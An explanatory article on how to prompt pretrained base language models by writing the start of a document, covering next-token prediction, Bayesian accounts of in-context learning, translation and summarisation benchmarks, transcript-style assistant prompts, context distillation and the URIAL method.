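# Prompting base language models with partial documents

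## Why a base model continues a request instead of answering it

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and estimates how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. Developers train large language models in stages, and the first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it web pages, along with books, articles and computer code. A base model is the model at the end of pretraining. Most developers then train it further, in what is called post-training, to turn it into the kind of assistant that people chat with.

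A base model has learned to continue documents but has had no separate training in following requests, so it often continues a plain request instead of answering it. To get useful output, people write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the text they want, such as a quiz page that breaks off after a question or an article with the word "Summary" under it. A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and a prompt of this kind is a document prompt.

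### One token at a time

The probability of a whole text is a product of smaller probabilities, one for each token. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2 in 2019, start from this factorisation. For a text x made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ:

P(x) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

During pretraining, at every position in a document, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2), given all the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text as a question, an instruction or a good answer. When a request appears in the training data, the model learns from whatever followed it on that page.

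A base model generates text one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token according to them and adds it to the text, and the model computes again with the longer text. No step checks whether the output serves the person who wrote the prompt. Early tokens also affect which tokens come later. If the first few tokens after a request happen to begin a second request, the text now looks like a list of requests, which makes a third more likely.

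Like base models, assistants generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper about the pitfalls of testing base models on reasoning, attributes the difference in their behavior to the training that follows pretraining. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on pairs of requests and good responses, with special markers to show where each response begins. Further training, such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), pushes the model toward responses that people prefer. Because a good response always follows the marker in the tuning data, the marker becomes a strong cue to produce one. A base model has no such cue, so the user has to supply it through the wording of the prompt.

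### A poem about bread and cheese

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a well-known example in *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May 2023. If the prompt is "write a poem about bread and cheese", a base model is liable to continue it with more requests; in Karpathy's words, it will "answer questions with more questions". If the prompt is instead "here is a poem about bread and cheese", the model is likely to continue with a poem.

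Both prompts name the same subject and the same kind of writing, but they usually appear in different kinds of documents. A bare instruction to write a poem belongs on a homework sheet or in a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. People write "Here is a poem about…" just above a poem. Karpathy offered the pair as an illustration and did not report how often either prompt succeeds.

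In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues measured a case of the same failure. The LAMBADA test requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 got 52.66% of these words right. The researchers found that most of its errors were good continuations of the sentence but could not have been its final word. The passage did not indicate that the next word had to end the sentence. A crude filter that ruled out common filler words raised accuracy to 63.24%, with no change to the model.

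A plausible continuation can be wrong even when the prompt has the right form. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. A page may pose a question, give answer C, and then explain why C is a mistake. A base model that has learned from such pages can continue "Question: … Answer:" with a wrong choice and an explanation of the error, as a textbook might. In one open pretraining corpus, they found worked examples of flawed reasoning, including a common mistake in applying supply and demand. Their argument is about what one can conclude from a base model's errors, and they do not estimate how often this one happens.

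Newer base models still have this problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a paper from July 2026, assumes that base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions", meaning prompts that contain no solved examples of the task. For most of its comparison, the paper therefore puts three solved question-and-answer pairs before the test question when prompting the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In another condition, which asked for a list of twenty draws from a distribution, it used one solved example. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the base model's lists came within 0.20 of the target on all five tasks, and the instruction-tuned version's came within 0.10. Much of the ability was already present before post-training, and one example was enough to elicit it.

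What developers mean by "base" has changed since Karpathy's talk. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model, because more recent ones, such as Llama or Mistral, may have been trained partly on the output of other language models. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model in early 2026, states that most "base" releases have some instruction data in their training. The company published a separate version, TrueBase, trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Many current base models have therefore been trained on at least some requests followed by answers that comply, and they may well write the poem more often than the 2023 example suggests.

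### Which document is this?

One can put the bread-and-cheese example into a formula. Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation, and d a kind of document that x might be the beginning of. Then:

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

For each kind of document, the formula multiplies the chance that the prompt comes from it by the chance that such a document would continue with y, then adds up the results. The formula goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who use a "latent concept" in place of d in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

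Suppose that only three kinds of document matter. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of document | Chance that a poem comes next | Weight after "Write a poem…" | Weight after "Here is a poem…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of writing exercises | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Forum page with requests and chatter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Poetry page | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After the bare request, the chance of a poem is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.13. After the rewritten opening, it is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.82.

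The first column of numbers is the same for both prompts, so the whole gain comes from the weights, not from the model getting better at verse. The bare request still works about one time in eight, and ten independent tries would produce at least one poem roughly three times in four, so a failed prompt is weak evidence of what a base model can do. The better prompt still fails almost one time in five.

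The weights follow from Bayes' rule. P(d | x) is proportional to P(d), how common the kind of document is, times P(x | d), how likely it is to contain exactly this text. Every line added to a prompt is therefore evidence about the document, and solved examples are strong evidence. Suppose (again an invented number) that one question-and-answer pair is four times as likely on a quiz page as in another kind of document. Three such pairs multiply the odds in favour of the quiz page by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

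Xie and colleagues prove a version of this. In their example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, gives "Polish" as the most likely next word. The prompt is an odd document because biographies do not switch to another person right after stating a nationality. Xie and colleagues show that the weight still concentrates on the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the task than the odd transitions between examples take away.

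The proof of the formula assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text exactly, and that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random process. The accompanying experiments use a small synthetic dataset. Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) restate the same formula and fit a Bayesian model to the behaviour of instruction-tuned models. Its predictions correlate with held-out results at r = 0.98. But in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. When the order of the data carries no information, any Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it takes in further data drawn from those same predictions. They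 tested for this property and found violations in three experiments.

These results are compatible if the formula is treated only as a description of the model's behaviour. It is a good guide to which rewording will help, but even a close fit to the outputs would not show that the network stores a list of document types and computes a weighted sum over them.

### From GPT-2 to "State of GPT"

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) presented GPT-2 as a model trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could still summarise, translate and answer questions to some degree if the preceding text made such a continuation likely.

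The summarisation test is the clearest example. Internet users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") above a short version of a long post. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens, and kept the first three generated sentences as the summary. The average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person, was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it, so the cue had changed what the model did. The summaries were still poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.55.

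To get translations from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues gave it a series of English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a final English sentence followed only by an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system at the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Even so, the scores surprised the researchers, who had filtered non-English pages out of the training data and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in it. Some of the skill probably came from English pages that quote a French phrase and then explain it. The researchers print several such passages and call them naturally occurring demonstrations.

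GPT-3 made the method practical. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it mainly with few-shot prompts, which place solved examples before the case to be solved. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once, and kept the model's parameters fixed. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure matched the best systems trained specially for the task under the same conditions.

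An appendix to the paper shows GPT-3 writing a poem without being explicitly asked for one. The prompt consisted of two poems, each under its title and author's name, followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and the name Wallace Stevens. GPT-3 supplied the missing poem because it was continuing an anthology, in which a poem follows each heading. Brown and colleagues tried a few prompts before settling on this one, then printed four samples without selecting among them. They cut each sample off where the model began a new title and author heading or moved into prose commentary.

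By mid-2020, GPT-3 users widely knew that the model continued the text it was given. When OpenAI (2020) opened the model to outside developers, its launch post described a "text in, text out" interface that returns a completion "attempting to match the pattern you gave it", and said developers could program it with a few examples. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter item from that summer, explained the trick of writing several questions and answers under "Q:" and "A:", adding a new question, and ending on a bare "A:". Early users also shared advice on how to write such prompts well.

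Three years later, Karpathy summarised this for a much wider audience in a talk that covered prompting along with the whole training process. Karpathy dated the discovery to around the time of GPT-2, when people noticed that they could get a base model to perform tasks by arranging "fake documents". The example document contained a passage of text, several questions with their answers, and one more question, which the model answers as it completes the page.

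In the talk, Karpathy also made the stronger claim that a user can make a base model act as an assistant with a prompt that looks like a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant and ends with the user's query. He was much less enthusiastic about this use, which he called "not very reliable".

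## Writing a document whose next part is the answer

A document prompt works best when its opening lines are common in documents that contain the wanted text and rare in other documents. Most of the work therefore lies in choosing a document and imitating its beginning. The steps, in order:

1. Ask where the wanted text would already exist. A summary sits at the foot of a long post, and the diagnosis of a software fault sits in a reply to a bug report. GPT-3 users in 2020 had another version of this question: if a person had already written the text, how would its first few sentences read?
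2. Write that document's title, setting and author. These lines indicate the topic, the level of detail and how competent the writing will be.
3. If the format is unusual, add a few finished examples. Vary their content, because anything they share may turn up in the answer.
4. Write the first words of the answer. They should settle its form and leave its conclusion open. Do not end on a space, since most models' tokens include the space before a word.
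5. Choose a stop sequence, a string that ends generation when the model produces it, such as the heading of the next item. Then set the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A value near 0 suits questions with one right answer, and a value nearer 1 suits fiction. At 0, base models easily get stuck repeating a phrase.
6. Sample about ten outputs and read the failures. Work out what kind of document each one would belong to, and change the line of the prompt that allowed it.

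### One question in three frames

Suppose the question is why bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter. (The main reason is that its starch recrystallises faster in the cold.) The three openings below are constructed examples. The first is a forum thread:

> Home Baking Forum › Storage › Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge? [SOLVED]
>
> Accepted answer, from a retired baker (214 votes):
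>
> The short explanation is that

This frame tends to produce a direct answer in plain words, perhaps with a tip about freezing the loaf. The answer may repeat kitchen folklore, which people on forums often state confidently. The vote count and the word "accepted" make a good post more likely. The page would continue with another reply, so the stop sequence should be the text that begins each new post.

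The same question can open a scientific paper:

> Storage temperature and the staling of white bread
>
> Abstract. Bread firms faster at 4 °C than at 20 °C. We show that the main cause is

If the document is a paper, the model is likely to continue it by explaining a mechanism in technical terms. But papers also report measurements and cite earlier work, and a base model will produce both whether or not they exist. It is safer to stop the output at the end of the abstract and to distrust any number in it.

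A question-and-answer page is the most compact:

> Kitchen science quiz: answer sheet
>
> 1. Why does a cut apple turn brown? Answer: An enzyme in the flesh reacts with oxygen in the air.
>
> 2. Why does bread go stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter? Answer:

With this document, the model is likely to write a one-sentence answer, which is easy to extract and mark right or wrong but leaves no room for reasoning. Because there is only one example, the model may also copy that example's content and name an enzyme as the cause. A line break works as the stop sequence because question 3 would come next.

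### Ruling out the other continuations

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) gives a rule for repairing prompts. A prompt should fit the desired continuation and also be "inconsistent with undesired continuations". Otherwise the model may continue the text as if its writer had a different purpose.

"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" gives an example that starts with the instruction "Translate French to English:", followed by a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" ("My body is a transformer of self"). When the model fails, it most often writes a second French sentence, since nothing in the prompt shows that the French passage has ended. A line break after the sentence makes English more likely, but a French passage can run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English"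 limits the passage to one sentence. Quotation marks around the French also help, although dialogue may contain quotation marks too. The most reliable version puts the label "French:" before the sentence and ends the prompt with "English:" on a new line, because a translation is then almost the only reasonable continuation.

Reynolds and McDonell tested the labels on WMT'14, a standard set of French sentences with English reference translations. They used Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to developers. They again scored the translations with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU counts the single words and short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and it penalises translations that are too short.

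| Prompt format | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: / English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the two labels alone beat ten examples in the GPT-3 paper's format by more than five points. A frame in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase" did about as well. Adding one example to the plain labels lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell examined the outputs and found that the model had treated the example and the test sentence as parts of one continuous story. The score recovered with ten examples.

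The test covers only one task, and on Babbage the translator frame beat ten examples but the plain labels did not. Large numbers of examples helped more than any rewording. The GPT-3 paper reported 38.3 with 64 examples on a model with 13 billion parameters, higher than every score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat the 64-example run within the limits of OpenAI's service, and their scores for the paper's own format were lower than the published ones (24.1 against 31.4 with one example). They had inferred that Curie was the 13-billion model, but Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) list it at 6.7 billion in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. The GPT-3 paper still reported 36.4 with 64 examples at that size. Comparisons within the table are therefore safer than comparisons with the GPT-3 paper.

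### Do examples teach a task or locate it?

The title of the GPT-3 paper calls language models "few-shot learners", and Reynolds and McDonell objected to that description. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the model. In their view, the examples mainly locate a task that the model learned in pretraining.

The theory of Xie and colleagues supports this view, because in it the examples only shift weight among concepts in the training data. In their experiments, small models trained on synthetic text failed on prompts built from concepts outside that text. In one setting, a few examples gave worse results than none, though adding more made up the loss, much as Curie's performance dipped with a single translation. Xie and colleagues suggest that the odd structure of a list of examples distracts the model at first. Rearranging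 the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10–40%.

Pan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate locating a task the model already knows from learning a new one. In one condition they gave the examples random labels, so a rave review might be labeled "negative". The model could infer the kind of task and the possible answers from these examples, but not which answer goes with which text. In another condition they used arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels and left out the task description, so the model had to learn from the examples which label went with which text.

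Across 16 classification datasets, models did clearly better than chance with random labels. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and more examples brought almost no further gain with random labels, but raised accuracy steeply with arbitrary ones. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's open 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones.

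Small models mostly locate tasks, while large ones can also learn a new mapping. This helps explain why Min and colleagues (2022) found that correct labels hardly matter, since most of their experiments, as Pan and colleagues point out, used models of at most 13 billion parameters. However, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may have seen many texts that assign arbitrary codes to categories, in which case it is only locating a more abstract task, even in the second condition.

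Later work has not settled the dispute. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a transformer block, the repeated unit of these networks, gives the same output with a context as it would without the context but with slightly different weights. In that sense every prompt briefly retrains the model. But the equivalence applies to a title as well as to a set of solved examples, so it cannot show that the examples taught the model anything new. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in a large set of experiments that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, argue that models do more than recall training text but less than run an independent symbolic algorithm.

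The two abilities, recognising a task and learning one, may interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse results from examples. The language of locating is still common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples as a way to activate the right part of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters.

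What a prompt needs to include depends on the task. Translation and summarising are common in the training data, so a good label or title may be enough. A company's private scheme for sorting complaints is not, so that task needs many correct examples and a large model.

### Does familiar-looking text work better?

If a prompt mainly locates something the model has learned, prompts that resemble the training data should work better. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Low perplexity means the text looks familiar to the model. They collected roughly 90 to 180 wordings of the prompt for each of nine tasks.

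Small changes in wording had large effects. On a news-sorting task, the 175-billion-parameter OPT was right 40.9% of the time after "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time after "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Over all 108 wordings for that task, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81, so the more familiar prompts did much better. On film reviews the correlation was +0.20, so the more familiar prompts did slightly worse. When the researchers replaced handwritten prompts with the three most familiar wordings, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points with OPT and by 2.3 with Bloom, another open model, but Bloom lost 12.5 points on the news task. Familiarity is useful for deciding which prompts to try first, but they still need to be tested.

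Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, report a much larger gain. They rewrote the prompts for three language-understanding tasks as open questions. The original prompts had restricted the output to choices such as "True or False". For example, a prompt that asked whether "his" referred to Mark became "What does 'his' refer to?" The average accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, rose from 41.7% to 71.5%. In a 2% sample of GPT-J's training text, open questions were about 1,000 times as common as the restrictive format.

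Some of this gain probably came from reducing the model's strong bias towards certain answer words. Correcting for that bias while keeping the old format raised the score on one task from 22.0% to 58.9%, compared with 83.3% for the open question. On another task, the correction raised the score from 53.0% to 59.2% and the open question raised it to 62.0%, so most of the improvement there did not require a familiar format. More precise questions also helped. When Arora and colleagues cut the passage about Mark down to the words "his dog" and asked "Whose dog?", accuracy on that task rose from 69.2% to 74.7%.

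A web address at the top of a prompt can indicate a source, but its effect depends on how well the model has learned to link addresses with texts, and ordinary pretraining teaches little of this. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com before test questions. This raised the average score over ten tasks by 0.1 points for an ordinary base model with 1.6 billion parameters, and by 0.5 points for a model that had seen each document's web domain during most of its pretraining. The Wikipedia address made the output of both models less toxic, with a larger effect on the model that had trained with addresses.

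If a model's training included web addresses, the full address gives it more information than the site name alone. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain usually indicates a text's format and quality, and the rest of the address its topic. A prompt for such a model should therefore include a plausible page path as well as a site.

### Reading the failures

In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Sabeti (2020) gave GPT-3 an invented story title and author under four different opening lines. Four of the 24 outputs were not stories. They included a summary and a copyright notice, which often follow a title and an author's name on real pages.

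The opening line also affected the quality of the writing. One version introduced "an award winning short story", and another read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". One story that followed the second line began "The story of they come from the earth, is a true one." Sabeti had predicted the order of quality and did not have the stories rated blind, so this is only an illustration. Gao and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model they had trained with web addresses. On a common-sense test with no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

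Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot translation prompt failed, the model often had not attempted a translation. It wrote more French, or it produced blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. They recommend that benchmarks report scores with and without such cases, because an average combines bad translations with missing ones. The table lists common failures and the repairs that the evidence above and the logic of the method suggest.

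| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | The prompt looks like a list of questions | Show one answered question, then write the first words of the next answer |
| Blanks or underscores | The page looks like a worksheet | Call it an answer sheet and include a completed item |
| Content copied from an example | The example and the new case look like one story | Add more varied examples, mark them as separate, or remove them |
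| Text that runs past the answer | The real document would continue | Add a stop sequence and a length limit |
| Invented references | Papers cite sources, and the model imitates the form | Stop before the references, or supply real ones and check every citation |
| Careless work | The title, author or spelling suggests a weak writer | Correct the errors and choose a competent author and a respected setting |

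A prompt can produce the right kind of document with the wrong content. Reynolds and McDonell print a story, with gaps for GPT-3 to fill, in which the narrator types a question into an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer it. When the question was how to make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, the name on the machine's screen was Elon Musk. The narrator was surprised not to get a philosopher or a computer scientist. The prompt called for a name that would suit the story, and a celebrity's name probably suits it better than a specialist's. A user who wants a specialist's answer should write the specialist's name or profession into the prompt.

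In their other example, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) given f(x) = x*x, and the prompt continued "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27. It then correctly gave f(3) as 9 but again concluded that f(f(3)) = 27. The correct answer is 9*9, or 81. The output looks like a worked solution, but the wrong answer appeared in its first line, before the useful step. Reynolds and McDonell warn that once the model has written a verdict, the reasoning after it tends only to justify it. They propose delaying the verdict by having software check after each token how likely the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is" would be as the next piece of text, and insert it when that probability peaks. For a problem this short, a simpler fix is to end the prompt with "First, f(3) =", so that the 9 comes before any final answer.

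## Making an assistant out of a written transcript

Each prompt described so far produces one kind of output, such as a translation or a story. An assistant has to handle whatever the user types, so it needs a document in which almost any request could appear and get a useful reply. A written conversation between a person and a helpful assistant is such a document. A transcript prompt is the beginning of such a conversation, ending where the assistant would speak next.

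### The parts of a transcript prompt

The table takes apart a constructed example, an assistant for gardeners. Everything except the stop sequence goes into a single text.

| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Framing sentence | "Below are conversations between gardeners and an AI assistant. The assistant is friendly and accurate, and mentions any doubts." | Sets the kind of document and the assistant's character |
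| Speaker labels | "Gardener:" and "Assistant:", each at the start of a line | Mark who is speaking |
| Sample exchange | The gardener's line is "Can I plant garlic in spring?" The assistant's line is "You can, but the bulbs will be smaller, because garlic needs a cold spell." | Sets the length, tone and quality of a reply |
| Separator | A line of dashes | Marks the end of one conversation and the start of another |
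| User's question | "Why are the lower leaves on my tomatoes turning yellow?", after the gardener's label | Puts the real request where the sample question stood |
| Open label | "Assistant:", with nothing after it | Makes a reply the likeliest next text |
| Stop sequence | "Gardener:", as a setting in the software | Ends generation before the model writes the gardener's next line |

To continue the conversation, the software adds the model's reply and the user's next message to the transcript, each under its label, and runs the model again on the full text.

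### Fourteen invented conversations

Anthropic ran the first large test of the method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. Their base models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Two of the researchers wrote the conversations quickly, before the team had any evaluations to aim at. The copy that jareddk posted as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* opens with a paragraph describing an assistant that is helpful, polite and "humble-but-knowledgeable". The speakers are labeled "Human:" and "Assistant:". In one conversation, the assistant explains why people salt the water for spaghetti. In another, it suggests looking up the result of a Bangladeshi election elsewhere, then gives the result and adds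 that the user should check it. According to Askell and colleagues, none of the conversations contains a refusal to help with something dangerous.

The team wrote about 200 test comparisons, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. In each, a model had to prefer the better response to a query. The score of a response a to a query q was log [P(a | q) / P(a)], which measures how much the query raises the probability of the response. Dividing by P(a) matters because a long response is improbable whatever the query. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models gained more. They improved even on harmlessness, which the sample conversations did not demonstrate, so the general description of the assistant's character probably contributed.

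To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic openings the reduction was greatest in the largest models. Part of the drop may have come from the wording of the test, because only the prompted models were given a user's request for a non-toxic ending and the start of an assistant's reply promising one. The researchers also had to block the label "Human:" because the models went on to write the user's thanks, and friendly lines such as "Thanks! This looks great!" lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did.

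The prompt made small models worse at two tests of writing Python functions and made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. The models in these tests had extra training on code. Askell and colleagues suggest that the long prompt confused the small ones. The larger models' gain may come partly from the assistant's opening line, in which it claimed to have already tested the function, since working code is more likely to follow such a claim. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size.

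Paid workers also compared the models by holding conversations in which two models answered each message and choosing the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in total. The researchers left out models without a prompt because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place. A prompt with only one of the 14 conversations won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion, a modest loss. The true loss may be larger, because the workers preferred the 52-billion model to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time, and the researchers think that workers with brief instructions and a reason to hurry missed real differences.

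Askell and colleagues warn that a prompt may produce only an imitation of honesty. They want a model to describe its own abilities accurately, but a model continuing a transcript writes what an honest-seeming assistant would write, and might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. The election example has the same weakness. The assistant calls its memory "a bit hazy" and then gives the right number of seats, because the people who wrote the example could look up the result. A model can copy that modest tone whether or not it can answer correctly. The models did best on the honesty comparisons but still made up information in open conversation.

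### Training the prompt into the model

A prompt of 4,600 words filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens these models could process, and it required extra computation. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would free the space, but it has a different effect from prompting, as Askell and colleagues show with a counting example. Given the list 1, 2, …, 63 as a prompt, a model assigns very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not assign high probability to 64 at the start of a new text, although it quickly picks up the pattern once someone starts counting.

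Fine-tuning moves P(X), the model's estimate of how probable a text X is, towards the distribution that the prompt C came from. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and uses P(X | C), the probability of X given that C came just before it. A model fine-tuned on the conversations therefore learns that such conversations are common, which differs from answering as if it had just read them.

Context distillation trains a model to do the second of these. It adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

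L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the fixed prompt, X is text from a large corpus and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single next token v, it is

Σ_v p₀(v | C, earlier text) × log [p₀(v | C, earlier text) / p_θ(v | earlier text)]

The sum is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every token, and large when the new model gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under the prompted model. Only the original model receives the prompt, so the new model can match the original's predictions only by encoding the prompt's effect in its own parameters.

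The researchers put the prompt before two kinds of text, ordinary pretraining data and questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over the combined text, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, and grouped all other tokens into one extra category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many evaluations, but people preferred the model with the full prompt about 53% of the time. The advantage of distillation over plain fine-tuning also shrank when the researchers added a short prompt afterwards.

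Newer versions change the text that the model trains on. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, argue that a model trained on text from another source gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In their method, the model being trained writes a response without the prompt, and a model with the prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token. They also swap the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which pushes the trained model to concentrate on tokens to which the prompted model gives high probability. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) keeps the original order and changes only which model writes the text.

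Ye and colleagues tested their method on a long prompt for medical questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 59.4% correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. It reached 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after the new version, though the two methods did equally well on a safety task with the same model. Developers had already tuned these models as assistants. Context distillation, which Anthropic used to make a base model more like an assistant, is now also used to avoid processing long instructions.

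### Three examples and a preamble

The release of strong open base models in 2023 revived interest in transcript prompts. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2. For each request, software retrieved about nine similar requests from a collection, with answers written by ChatGPT, and added them to the prompt. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 78.4% of cases, compared with 11.4% when the prompt contained the request alone. With randomly chosen examples, the rate was 62.9%, so most of the gain came from having examples at all.

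Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did not use retrieval. Their method, URIAL, uses the same preamble and three question-and-answer pairs for every request, 1,011 tokens in total. They had compared base and tuned models token by token and concluded that tuning mainly changes style, so they wrote the sample answers in the style of ChatGPT. Two of the three answers open with a greeting and continue with a numbered list. The third declines to help torture a friend who stole money, and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities.

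Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions, with OpenAI's models scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, and its tuned version averaged 4.44. For Llama-2-70B, the scores were 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 for the tuned version. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower with URIAL (4.33) than its tuned version did (4.47). They concluded that tuning may matter less than people had believed when the base model is strong, though they still expected tasks such as coding and mathematics to need it. They also said that URIAL could handle longer conversations, but supported this only with a case study.

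Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the claim a harder test in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024, revised 2025). They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
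| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

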